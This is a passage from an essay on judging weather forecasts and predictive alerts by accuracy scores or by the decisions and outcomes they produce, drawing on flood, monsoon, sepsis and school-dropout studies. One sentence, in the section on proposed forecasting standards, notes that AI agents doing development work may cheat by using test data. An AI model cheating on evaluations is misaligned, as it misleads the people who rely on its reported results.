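The floods were also mostly slow. A big river like the Jamuna gives days of notice and stays high for weeks, which leaves time for a volunteer to walk round a village or for a payment to clear. At Hunt, Texas, the first phone alert came less than two hours ahead, in the middle of the night. A neighbour with a list of doors to knock on might do more good there than in Bihar, or might not reach them all in time.

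The flood and farming trials were all in South Asia, while the evidence on heat alerts comes from rich countries. *Evaluation of community-based heat adaptation interventions* (2025), a systematic review, found only three studies of heat warnings and deaths, all in the United States and Canada. Of 16 studies of wider heat plans, one was from a poorer country, India. Bangladesh has unusually accurate river forecasts and decades of practice with warnings, and nearly every poor household in the 2020 study could receive money by phone. In a country without these advantages, the same payment might arrive after the flood or go to the wrong village.

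## Scoring the forecast or scoring the decisions it supports

The trials in Bihar, Bangladesh and Nepal kept the forecast the same and changed what happened after it. Developers of AI forecasting tools change the forecast, often several times a year, and need to know whether each new version is better than the last. A trial with thousands of households for each version would take far too long, so they calculate a score instead. They can score the forecast by comparing it with the weather that followed, or they can score the decisions that somebody would make with it.

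### The case for accuracy scores

Airports, farmers, ferry companies and parents all use the same wind forecast, and a single accuracy score covers all of them. Scoring their decisions would require a separate test for each use, and Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, note that weather modellers cannot foresee every use when they develop a model. Anyone with past forecasts and weather records can also calculate an accuracy score in an afternoon. The score measures what the developer controls, and it would be odd to mark down a weather model because a county coordinator missed a warning.

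A well-chosen score is also hard to cheat. For probabilities, the usual choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of a flood and announces a probability q. The expected score is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², and lower is better. Announcing 30% gives 0.21, announcing 50% gives 0.25, announcing 0% gives 0.30, and no other number does as well as 30%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters always get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does equally well. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the score used the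 plain gap instead of the squared gap, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4q, so the forecaster would do best by announcing no chance of a flood.

The share of correct forecasts has a similar flaw when events are rare, because a forecaster who never predicts one still scores well. In 1884 an American, J. P. Finley, reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. The forecast researcher Allan Murphy described the episode in *The Finley Affair* (1996).

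The Brier score is proper, but it has a milder version of the same problem with rare events. The guide *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good score without any skill. Developers can address this by reporting how much the score improves on that of a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of floods.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misstate a probability, but a developer can still get a misleadingly good score by testing a model on weather from its training data. This is a risk with AI models because developers train them on nearly all the good records available.

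### Extreme Weather Bench

Much of the dissatisfaction with accuracy scores is about averages over the whole planet. Developers often judge global AI models by one or two such averages, sometimes for pressure patterns five kilometres up. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) is a free test set of events that hurt people. It covers heatwaves, severe freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring floods and heavy snow. The events date from 2020 to 2024, years that developers have often left out of training. Where they could, the researchers checked forecasts against weather stations, storm reports and observed cyclone tracks instead of the reconstructions of past weather that AI models learn from.

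They begin with the questions people ask about each hazard. For a heatwave, they measure how many days ahead a model predicted it and the model's errors in the peak temperature and the warmest night's temperature. The warmest night matters because people who can't cool down overnight are more likely to die. For a cyclone, they measure the errors in the place, time and strength of landfall.

These questions reveal differences that don't show up in an average. In the June 2021 heatwave in British Columbia and the US Pacific Northwest, ECMWF's AI model was the only one of three AI models to forecast the peak temperature more accurately than ECMWF's traditional model at every lead time. None of the three beat the traditional model on the overnight low. For cyclones in the Eastern Hemisphere, the AI models had larger errors in landfall wind speed than the traditional model.

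Testing a model only on disasters rewards overprediction, because a model that predicted a disaster every day would score well. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. McGovern and colleagues therefore added marginal days, when heat, cold or storms were less extreme. The AI models had lower false alarm ratios than the traditional model on days with severe thunderstorm outbreaks, but they generally predicted too much severe weather on the marginal days.

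Extreme Weather Bench does not yet include floods, and it scores only single best-guess forecasts, although its developers plan to add probabilities. They say its measures capture a forecast's value as well as its quality, but they also concede that an accurate forecast has very little value if nobody uses it. Each measure still compares a forecast with the weather, so the benchmark is a test of accuracy. It is a much better one than a planetary average, and a developer choosing between two versions of a global model should prefer it.

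### Quality and value

McGovern and colleagues take their distinction from Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which describes three ways a forecast can be good. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, which proper scoring rules encourage. It has quality if it matches the weather that follows, and value if people who use it to make decisions end up better off.

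Forecast quality and value often go together, but not always. *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate and almost worthless. It also describes a detailed model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms over a region but puts them in the wrong places. By most standard measures that is a poor forecast, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast for the region. Murphy warned that the relationship between quality and value is not linear, and that if quality is reduced to one number, value may sometimes fall as quality rises.

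### When protecting pays

The simplest way to measure value is the cost-loss model, which the campsite example relied on. Someone can pay a fixed cost to protect themselves, or do nothing and suffer a loss if the hazard comes. If they protect, they pay the cost whatever happens. If they don't, their expected loss is the probability of the hazard times the loss. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when

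probability × loss > cost, or probability > cost ÷ loss.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. If sandbags save only half the furniture, only that half counts as the loss.

Suppose there are 5 floods in 100 days. Forecast A gives a 5% chance of a flood every day. Forecast B gives a 50% chance on 20 days, which include all five floods, and 0% on the other 80. For A, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.9025 on each flood day and 0.0025 on each of the others, so its Brier score is 0.0475. For B, the squared gap is 0.25 on each of the 20 days and zero on the rest, so its score is 0.05. B scores slightly worse than A, even though A gives only the long-run average.

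If an unprotected flood costs a shopkeeper 10 and moving the stock upstairs costs 1, the cost-loss ratio is 10%. With forecast A, the shopkeeper never moves the stock, because its 5% probability is below 10%, and loses 50 over the period. With forecast B, the shopkeeper moves it on 20 days and loses 20. A second shopkeeper has heavier stock that costs 4 to move, so the ratio is 40%. This shopkeeper also never moves the stock with A and loses 50, but with B moves it 20 times and pays 80.

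So the forecast with the better accuracy score helps neither of them, while the other forecast saves the first shopkeeper 30 and costs the second an extra 30.

Someone who prefers accuracy scores could fairly reply that B deserved its worse Brier score. Floods followed on only 25% of the days when B gave a 50% chance, so it was badly calibrated, which hurt the second shopkeeper. If the developer corrects B to 25% on those days, its Brier score falls to 0.0375, better than A's, and the second shopkeeper no longer pays for needless moves.

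But calibration doesn't remove the conflict. Forecast C gives 100% on two of the flood days and about 3% on the other 98 days, three of which also flood, so it is calibrated too.

| Forecast | Brier score | Total cost if protecting costs 1 | Total cost if protecting costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5% every day | 0.0475 | 50 | 50 |
| B: 50% on 20 days, otherwise 0% | 0.0500 | 20 | 80 |
| B corrected: 25% on the same 20 days | 0.0375 | 20 | 50 |
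| C: 100% on two flood days, otherwise about 3% | 0.0291 | 32 | 38 |
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Forecast C has the best Brier score of the four imperfect ones, and it suits the second shopkeeper best. The first shopkeeper and the campsite, where the ratio was 1%, are better off with the corrected B. The campers would then move on 20 nights and be safe from every flood, whereas with C they would have to move on all 100, because C gives even the quiet nights a 3% risk.

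### Whose costs are in an accuracy score

The Brier score favours C because it measures cost averaged over an unusual mix of users. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) explain in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* that every proper scoring rule corresponds to a cost function, which assigns a cost to each combination of action and weather. Anyone who picks a score therefore also picks a set of costs, whether or not they mean to.

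The Brier score corresponds to a crowd of people who each stand to lose 1 in a flood, with cost-loss ratios spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When the forecast probability is p, everyone whose ratio is below p protects. If no flood comes, their unnecessary spending averages p²/2 over the whole crowd. If a flood comes, people with ratios above p are unprotected and lose more than they would have paid for protection given a perfect forecast. This extra loss averages (1 − p)²/2 over the whole crowd. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none), so it is exactly twice the crowd's average extra cost from an imperfect forecast.

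Only a tenth of the crowd have ratios below 10%, and only one in a hundred have a ratio at or below the campers'. Decisions that protect lives mostly have low ratios, because a needless night in a school hall is minor compared with a death. An accuracy score is therefore dominated by people for whom protection is a large burden relative to the harm, while flood warnings are mainly for people with low ratios.

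One remedy is to keep a proper scoring rule but give more weight to the part of the range that matters, such as temperatures above a dangerous level. Experts usually choose the weights by hand. Shahroudi and colleagues instead train a neural network to find weights that make the accuracy score agree with the losses in a particular task, which helps when nobody can specify the weights. The training still requires examples of the losses that resulted from decisions.

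They also point out that an ideal forecast, one that always gave the true probabilities, would rank first on both accuracy and decisions, so the rankings conflict only among imperfect forecasts. All real forecasts are imperfect, but their point is a reason to expect fewer conflicts as models improve.

### Value for every kind of user

Researchers can also avoid choosing a user by calculating a forecast's relative economic value for every user. This value is 0 for a forecast that is no more useful than knowing the long-run frequency, and 1 for a perfect forecast. The first shopkeeper would pay 50 without a forecast, 20 with forecast B and 5 with a perfect one, so B saves 30 of a possible 45, a relative value of 0.67. For the second shopkeeper the value is −1, because B adds 30 to the bill and a perfect forecast would have cut 30 from it.

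*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares the value of two AI models to users with different cost-loss ratios. One produces a set of possible forecasts, and the other, an earlier model, gives a single forecast. One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 6% and 56%, while the set had value for those between 1% and 89%. The set gives users a probability, so each can choose their own threshold for acting instead of having to use the same one.

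Forecasts still serve very cautious users badly. In tests reported in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the models provided little or no value for rain and wind when the ratio was below 1%. Part of the reason may be how developers calculate the probabilities. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes an AI model that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, uses a common method: run the model many times and count the share of runs in which the rain passes a threshold. With 50 runs, the smallest chance above zero is 2%. A camp director who ought to act at 1% can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 1.5% risk when neither produces a run above the threshold.

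Published values can also overstate what a user would gain. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that its figures are the most a user could gain, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each cost-loss ratio after seeing the results. By that method, B's value for the second shopkeeper would be 0 instead of −1, since the best threshold is one that B never reaches. But a shopkeeper who took the 50% at face value would have lost the extra 30.

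### Decision calibration

Measuring costs alone can still miss a problem, because a forecast can lead someone to a reasonable action while misleading them about the cost to expect. Raeth and Ludwig therefore also measure decision calibration. A forecast is decision-calibrated for a user if the cost the user would expect from the forecast matches the cost they actually incur. The difference between the two is the cost gap.

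A third shopkeeper would pay 6 to move the stock. Forecast B's 50% is below this shopkeeper's ratio of 60%, so the shopkeeper does nothing and expects to lose 100 over the 20 risky days (half of 20 floods at 10 each). The actual loss is 50, which leaves a cost gap of 50. For the first shopkeeper the gap is zero, even though B's probabilities are just as wrong, because 25% and 50% lead to the same choice and moving the stock costs 1 whether or not the river rises. The second shopkeeper also has a gap of zero, since the expected and actual costs are both 80, but would have been better off ignoring the forecast. A good forecast should therefore give its users low costs as well as a small gap, which is why Raeth and Ludwig report both.

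Researchers compared ECMWF's traditional set of 50 forecasts with 50 from an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen, for Europe in 2021 and up to 15 days ahead. The two sets scored about equally well on the standard measure for temperature, which is equivalent to the sum of the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. The researchers then simulated users who had to act on the forecasts.

The first was a grower deciding whether to protect plants from frost. Raeth and Ludwig varied the temperature at which the plants die, from −4°C to 4°C, and the cost of protecting them needlessly relative to the cost of losing them. At 15 days ahead, growers of hardy plants paid up to 15% less with the AI forecasts, while growers of plants that die in mild cold paid up to 11% more, so the better model could depend on the crop.

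The second was an authority deciding whether to take measures against heat, with danger levels from 30°C to 38°C. Again the standard scores were about the same. The AI model did better at the highest danger levels, with costs up to 9% lower for forecasts ten days ahead. It also did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

The third was a wind farm operator who promises to deliver a certain amount of power and pays a penalty for falling short. The two models differed little here. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the operator makes decisions across the whole range of wind speeds and errors cost about the same everywhere, so scoring its decisions is much like scoring accuracy. Even so, one day ahead, when most of the trading happens, the AI model had slightly lower costs despite a slightly worse accuracy score.

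The study is good evidence that rankings can reverse, but weaker evidence of how much that matters in practice. The largest differences for frost came 10 to 15 days ahead, but a grower can decide whether to cover plants much closer to the frost. The percentages are the extremes among many combinations of settings. Each model was also checked against a different reconstruction of the weather, which could account for some of the difference. The cost gap was calculated day by day, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast has a gap on any day when its user takes a chance. The costs users paid are a more dependable result than the gap.

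### Choosing a model for 38 million farmers

Decision-based scoring has already influenced which AI forecasts people receive. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could help Indian farmers who depend on rain decide when to plant. Farmers who plant after an early burst of rain can lose their crop if a dry spell follows.

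Masiwal and colleagues needed a definition of the start of the monsoon that suited planting. An existing definition, designed for farming, sets the start at the first five-day wet spell that brings as much rain as is typical for the place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. A forecaster using that rule would have to predict the weather an extra month ahead. Masiwal and colleagues dropped the dry-spell condition and instead screened out false starts using the usual date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip.

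They compared six AI models and ECMWF's traditional model with a simple baseline, the average monsoon start date in each area. Besides the average error in days, they counted misses and false alarms, because a forecast that leads farmers to plant much too early can do more harm than one that is a few days off. The monsoon starts only once a year, so there are only about six test cases from after the models' training data end. They also ran the models on weather from 1965 to 1978, before most of the training data begin.

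Up to 15 days ahead, most models beat the baseline. In the core monsoon zone across central India, they were about two days closer to the true date, with fewer misses and a similar rate of false alarms. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the baseline, although a few kept some skill to about three weeks. When the same models were scored on the continental winds that change with the monsoon, most still beat the baseline at 16 to 30 days. A ministry that relied on the meteorologists' wind measure could have promised farmers useful forecasts a week or two further ahead than the rain forecasts justified.

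No model was best on every measure, and all the models that gave probabilities were overconfident, like forecast B. The researchers ruled out one model because nobody could run it in time for the season, one because it did poorly several weeks ahead, one because in some years it failed to predict any start to the monsoon, and one because it was too slow to test on enough past years. That left ECMWF's AI model and Google's NeuralGCM. The team blended the two models' forecasts with historical rainfall to correct the probabilities, and in 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted the results to about 38 million farmers.

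That year the monsoon reached the south unusually early and then stalled, leaving much of central India dry for almost three weeks. Both models had predicted the stall in forecasts that began on 20 May. This is impressive because the average dates did not indicate a stall, but this is evidence from only one season.

The benchmark averages rainfall over four-degree squares, about ten of which cover the core zone. Each is roughly 440 kilometres from north to south, so two farmers at opposite ends of a square would get the same date. Leaving out areas where the start date varied a lot within a square reduced this problem. The benchmark measures how useful the forecasts could have been, not whether farmers planted at a better time. The main reason to expect that they did is the Telangana trial, in which farmers changed their planting after receiving a similar forecast. India's weather service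 has since launched its own AI monsoon model (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026).

### Drizzle and the last three floods

Few agriculture ministries have a team that can do what Masiwal and colleagues did, and a growing number of sellers are offering them forecasts. AI models are so cheap to run that these sellers now include start-ups, app developers and university groups. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (October 2026), Aitken, Tippett and colleagues warn that buyers who can't tell good forecasts from bad ones will tend to buy cheap ones, and bad forecasts will drive out good ones. They propose standards to prevent this.

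In one invented example, a minister checks that a leading global model has a low average error for rainfall and sends its forecasts to farmers, who need dry days to harvest. But the model has a "drizzle" bias, which several top AI models share, and often predicts a little rain on days that turn out dry. It predicts more than twice as many wet days as there are, so farmers find few days when they dare to harvest.

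Predicting drizzle on dry days barely changes the average error, because the differences are squared. Suppose a month has 10 wet days and the model predicts 22, with a millimetre of drizzle on each of the 12 extra days. Those 12 mistakes add 12 to the total squared error, while underestimating one storm by 20 millimetres adds 400. Yet the forecast leaves the farmer 8 days to harvest instead of 20. Ignoring predicted rain below some small amount may be enough to fix this, but nobody will do so without first checking how the forecast affects the farmer's decision.

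In their other example, a group shows that its model predicted the start of each of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency prepares a major response to the next prediction, and no flood comes. The model had predicted ten large floods when only three occurred, but the group had never reported the false alarms.

Aitken and colleagues suggest four principles: forecasters should be open about their methods, make relevant comparisons, demonstrate their skill on data not used to build the model, and offer forecasts useful for a particular decision. A company should compare its product with the best free models as well as with historical averages, because a forecast that beats the average by 30% is a poor purchase if a free one beats the average by 45%. Forecasters should run their tests on a regular schedule, such as weekly, and not only in the days before a known flood. They should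 store each forecast with a third party when they issue it, so that others can check it later.

Several rules address ways that developers can get misleadingly good scores even with a proper scoring rule. A developer can choose a model's features by looking at its results on the test years, or adjust the definition of a dry spell until the model does well. Testing in a new country doesn't help if the model was trained on global weather data, because that data includes the country's weather. If AI agents do the development work, Aitken and colleagues want people to be able to certify that the agents did not use the test data, since AI models sometimes cheat.

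Two parts of the standards deal most directly with users. Evaluators should test the advice farmers will receive, including the threshold that triggers it, as well as the model behind it. Whoever sends the message should also try it on people first, because a farmer told there is a 90% chance of rain may expect heavy rain and spend money preparing for a flood. But these are proposals, and Aitken and colleagues say they developed the rules about users less fully than those about checking the forecast. A forecast could meet most of the standards and still reach farmers in a form they can't use.

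### Users who follow the forecast

Calculating decision value requires assuming a user, who is nearly always hypothetical. Raeth and Ludwig assume someone who fully believes the forecast's probabilities and always picks the action with the lowest expected cost. People who hold the second, third and fourth views would say that this assumption excludes most of what goes wrong.

The size of the benefit depends on how many people act on the forecast. In the invented district, only about a quarter of the people with a forecast in time got out of danger. If only a quarter of shopkeepers like the first one followed forecast B, and the rest carried on as before, the average saving would be 7.5 instead of 30. B would still be the better forecast for them, but a government choosing between a better model and more volunteers needs to know how much each would save. If it assumed that everyone followed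 the forecast, it would overestimate the model's benefit fourfold.

If someone has no way to leave, the cost-loss rule would not have them go at any probability, so every forecast has zero value to them. If a developer averages the value only over users who can act, these people drop out of the score, and the developer will see no reason to consider them.

The costs are also mostly guesses. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather decisions with a documented cost function and found none, possibly because such figures are commercially or politically sensitive, so they made up plausible ones. They suggest that economists and insurers have methods for estimating real ones.

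How much this matters depends on the question. A shopkeeper choosing between the corrected forecast B and forecast C needs to know only whether moving the stock costs more or less than a sixth of the loss, which most shopkeepers could answer. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) plots the value of AI forecasts against the cost-loss ratio for electricity companies that send repair crews out before a storm, so each company can find its own place on the curve without publishing its costs. The value was highest at a ratio of about 2%, close to how often the damaging events occurred. Theory predicts this, because a company with that ratio has the hardest choice without a forecast. The peak value fell by a fifth, from 0.377 to 0.302, as the lead time grew from one day to five.

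Putting a dollar figure on the benefit is much harder. The same study estimates that sending crews early is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,546 per county per day. Using the same forecasts but assuming that lost electricity is worth more and repairs are faster, it puts the limit at $15,457.

Even with perfect information about costs, an evaluator would still have to choose whose costs to use. In the campsite example, the campers' threshold for leaving was 1% and the official's was about 17%. If the developer tuned the AI system to the costs reported by the official, who would buy and use it, the system would score well on decision value but recommend staying put on a night with a 10% chance of a flood.

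## Accurate alerts in hospitals and schools

Decision scores are calculated as if somebody follows the forecast. To find out whether people do, and whether it helps them, researchers have to give a tool to some users and withhold it from others, then count downstream outcomes. Those counts reflect everything the scores leave out, including alerts nobody read, staff too busy to respond, and harm from treatments prompted by false alarms. The case for judging AI decision support this way is that people buy such tools to change those outcomes.

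Developers can fairly object that outcomes take time to appear and depend on much besides the tool. An accurate tool can look worthless in a hospital with too few nurses to act on its alerts, but that hospital needs to know this before buying it.

Disasters offer few chances to run such tests. Hospitals and schools offer many, and they have used predictive alerts for more than a decade.

### Two reviews of sepsis alerts

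Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. Doctors want to treat it within hours, but the early signs are easy to miss, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff to likely cases. Like a hazard warning, the alert depends on people acting on it: a nurse or doctor must see it, believe it and start treatment.

Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients and found that patients were 19% less likely to die in departments with an alert system. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled only randomised trials, seven in total with 3,409 patients, and concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend screening for sepsis.

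The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. In the trials, the odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty range ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. If 14% of patients would otherwise die, as in the emergency department studies, that means about 14% fewer deaths, with a range from 36% fewer to 15% more. The earlier review's 19% reduction lies well inside that range. The trials were too small to show whether alerts reduced deaths.

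The larger review is more precise, but only one of its 22 studies was randomised. Many of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and deaths from serious infections may have been falling anyway. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, tested this with the records of 607,980 patients at three English hospital trusts, two with digital alerts and one with a paper checklist. At each trust the odds of death were lower after the tool was introduced. After adjusting for existing trends and changes in who was admitted, the researchers still found a clear fall at only one trust, which used a digital alert.

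Alerts can also change who counts as a sepsis patient, because they prompt staff to record more cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 people with sepsis and 14 die. After it installs an alert, staff also diagnose sepsis in 30 people with milder infections, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 14% to 11.5% (15 out of 130), a relative drop of 18%, though the alert has saved nobody. Honeyford and colleagues avoided this problem by counting everyone admitted with a serious bacterial infection, whether or not staff had recorded sepsis.

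Kim and colleagues also note that most of the hospitals introduced treatment steps along with the alert. Their result therefore reflects the combined effect of the alert and the treatment steps. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it can't show how much the prediction contributed.

An older review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, estimated 29% fewer deaths with alerts. It used 30 non-randomised studies to set the starting assumption for its analysis of six trials, so any bias in those studies carried over into the estimate.

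### Sixty thousand patients in Saudi Arabia

The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, reported its results in December 2024, too late for either review. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) had set out the plan for it three years earlier. Software in five Saudi hospitals looked for patients with two of three danger signs (abnormal breathing rate, blood pressure or mental state) within 12 hours. At first the alerts were hidden from staff on every ward. Groups of wards then began to see them at different times, in random order.

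Critical Care Reviews summarized the results for 60,055 patients. Of patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without them. Yet after adjusting for the ward and the period, the researchers estimated that alerts cut the risk of death by 15% (range 7% to 23%).

Both results can be true. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and wards gained the alerts as it went on, so more patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission (about 12%, against 5% of the others). If the alert group was sicker, an equal death rate could hide a real benefit. But the evidence for that benefit then depends entirely on how well a statistical model adjusted for the pandemic. In Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a physician complains that the published conclusion mentions neither the tiny raw difference nor that the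 trial counted only deaths in hospital.

The trial also found that patients on wards with alerts were more likely to need emergency resuscitation, start dialysis and catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. The increases were small (dialysis rose from 3.6% to 4.5% of patients) and some may again reflect sicker patients, but they remained after adjustment. Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% got new antibiotics during their ward stay when staff could see the alert, compared with 72% when staff could not. Accuracy scores don't measure the side effects of those extra prescriptions.

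The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international body that sets treatment standards, recommends that hospitals screen high-risk patients for sepsis as part of a wider programme. It recommends four other scoring systems over qSOFA, which it now advises against using alone. SCREEN, the biggest trial of sepsis alerts, used qSOFA.

The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, is one of the preferred systems for identifying patients at risk. Nurses record breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and each abnormal reading adds points. A total of five or more usually calls for an urgent review. Many studies have tested how well the score predicts that a patient will get worse. Far fewer have tested whether patients do better where staff use it, and most of those have serious weaknesses. Research on machine learning has a similar gap. According to *Advances in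 Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies measured anything beyond accuracy.

A score that catches more sick patients than qSOFA would probably lead to outcomes at least as good, but few studies have checked whether greater accuracy improves outcomes.

### After the alarm sounds

Sepsis is uncommon enough that a mediocre tool produces mostly false alarms. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an outside check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial tool, on 38,455 hospital stays. The tool caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that it also flagged 17% of patients who did not have sepsis. These figures imply that in 1,000 stays with about 66 sepsis cases, the tool would catch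 22 of them, miss 44 and raise 159 false alarms. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Under alarm overload, staff who respond to every alert, including false ones, have less time for their other patients, and staff who get used to dismissing alerts will sometimes dismiss a correct one. Researchers call the first error over-reliance, or acting on wrong advice, and the second under-reliance, or disregarding correct advice.

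Telling staff to trust the tool more reduces missed cases but increases unnecessary treatment, and telling them to trust it less does the reverse. Suppose one team treats half of the 181 flagged patients, chosen at random. It treats 11 people who have sepsis and about 80 who don't. Another team spends five minutes at each flagged patient's bedside before deciding, and treats 20 who have sepsis and 30 who don't. The second team does more good and less harm, even though both use the same software with the same accuracy score.

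In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered one. Within 12 hours, 14% of patients with visible alerts had a blood test for lactate, a sign of sepsis, compared with 10% of patients whose alerts were hidden. About 14% received fluids through a drip in the same period, compared with 7%, and some patients had both. Visible alerts changed what staff did, but most led to neither step. Some of that will be under-reliance and some will be good judgement about false alarms. The figures can't separate the two, because they don't show who had sepsis.

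In an older study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, the death rate among 6,877 patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Staff chose which alerts to confirm quickly, so the faster response may not explain the whole difference. They may have been quicker on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway.

Randomised trials provide better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which the sepsis alert also notified a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 without the alert. In a Thai trial of a machine-learning alert, the typical wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai hospital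 was already treating patients quickly, so recognising sepsis sooner could not speed up treatment much.

CONCERN, a system developed at Columbia University, mostly detects what nurses already suspect. It calculates an hourly risk score from how often nurses check on a patient and what they write down. Worried nurses tend to come back sooner, and the score lets the whole team see that worry. Sarah Rossetti, one of the system's developers, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it would not work without nurses' expert opinions.

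In a randomised trial of 60,893 hospital stays, published in 2025, patients whose teams saw the score had a 36% lower risk of dying in hospital (range 22% to 47%), according to a summary by Liu for the medical website JournalFeed. Their stays were also about a tenth shorter. The effect is more than twice SCREEN's, which is a reason for some caution until other hospitals repeat it. If it holds up, much of the gain probably came from the delivery stage of the warning chain, because somebody on the ward had already noticed that something was wrong.

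Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, interviewed and observed English hospital staff to learn when alerts are useful. Alerts worked better on general wards than in intensive care, when staff had used similar technology, and when several other alerts were not competing for their attention. Having an emergency outreach team on duty day and night also helped. Kerr County had no equivalent of such a team in July 2025.

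### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A school has years rather than hours to act on a prediction, which should make it easier to turn an accurate one into a good result. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, absences and family income. Staff could look up these estimates online at the start of each school year.

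*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the state's dropout early warning system with nearly a decade of data. The predictions were good. About 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk, so a high-risk student was about ten times as likely not to graduate on time. Even so, most high-risk labels were false alarms, at about the same rate that the Weather Service accepts for tornado warnings.

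To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students whose scores were just above or below the line between risk categories, much as the heat studies compared days near the alert threshold. Students just inside the higher category were about 5% more likely to graduate on time, but the range ran from 2% less likely to 12% more likely, so the system may have helped a little or not at all. This comparison would not detect any benefit that reached students on both sides of the line, for example if teachers looked at the scores and ignored the categories.

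Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools lacked the guidance and resources to give useful help to students labeled high-risk. The state recommended that schools start with these students. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe what schools should do for them, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Perdomo and colleagues' explanation is plausible but hard to check without those records. About two thirds of districts regularly used the website, and how often a school used it did not explain the weak result.

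Their other, more basic explanation is that Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income and race that knowing which school a student attends gives most of the information available for predicting whether they will graduate. Within one school, test scores and other personal details were only weakly related to who graduated. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have directed help just as well by ranking schools, without scoring any student. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that ranking schools would also be much easier to act on, since it is clearer how to support a struggling school than what to do about one child's 30% risk.

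Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some students respond much better than others, it would be useful to identify them. They also warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a general rule from later theory, that targeting individuals is better than targeting whole groups only when the groups are fairly equal and the budget is large. A small budget does the most good in the few worst-off schools, where a large share of students need help, but when the budget is large enough to reach schools where most students are doing fine, it becomes useful to identify those who aren't.

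Experiments with similar systems elsewhere have also had modest results. In a trial across 73 schools in three Midwestern states, schools that adopted an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that fewer students also failed courses. The system had no detectable effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages. Many of the schools had trouble putting the system into use, and a year is too short to see whether more students graduated.

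### More visits or better predictions

Wisconsin could have spent its money on more help for students instead of predicting who needed it. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, began a line of theoretical work on that choice. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, applied it to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need.

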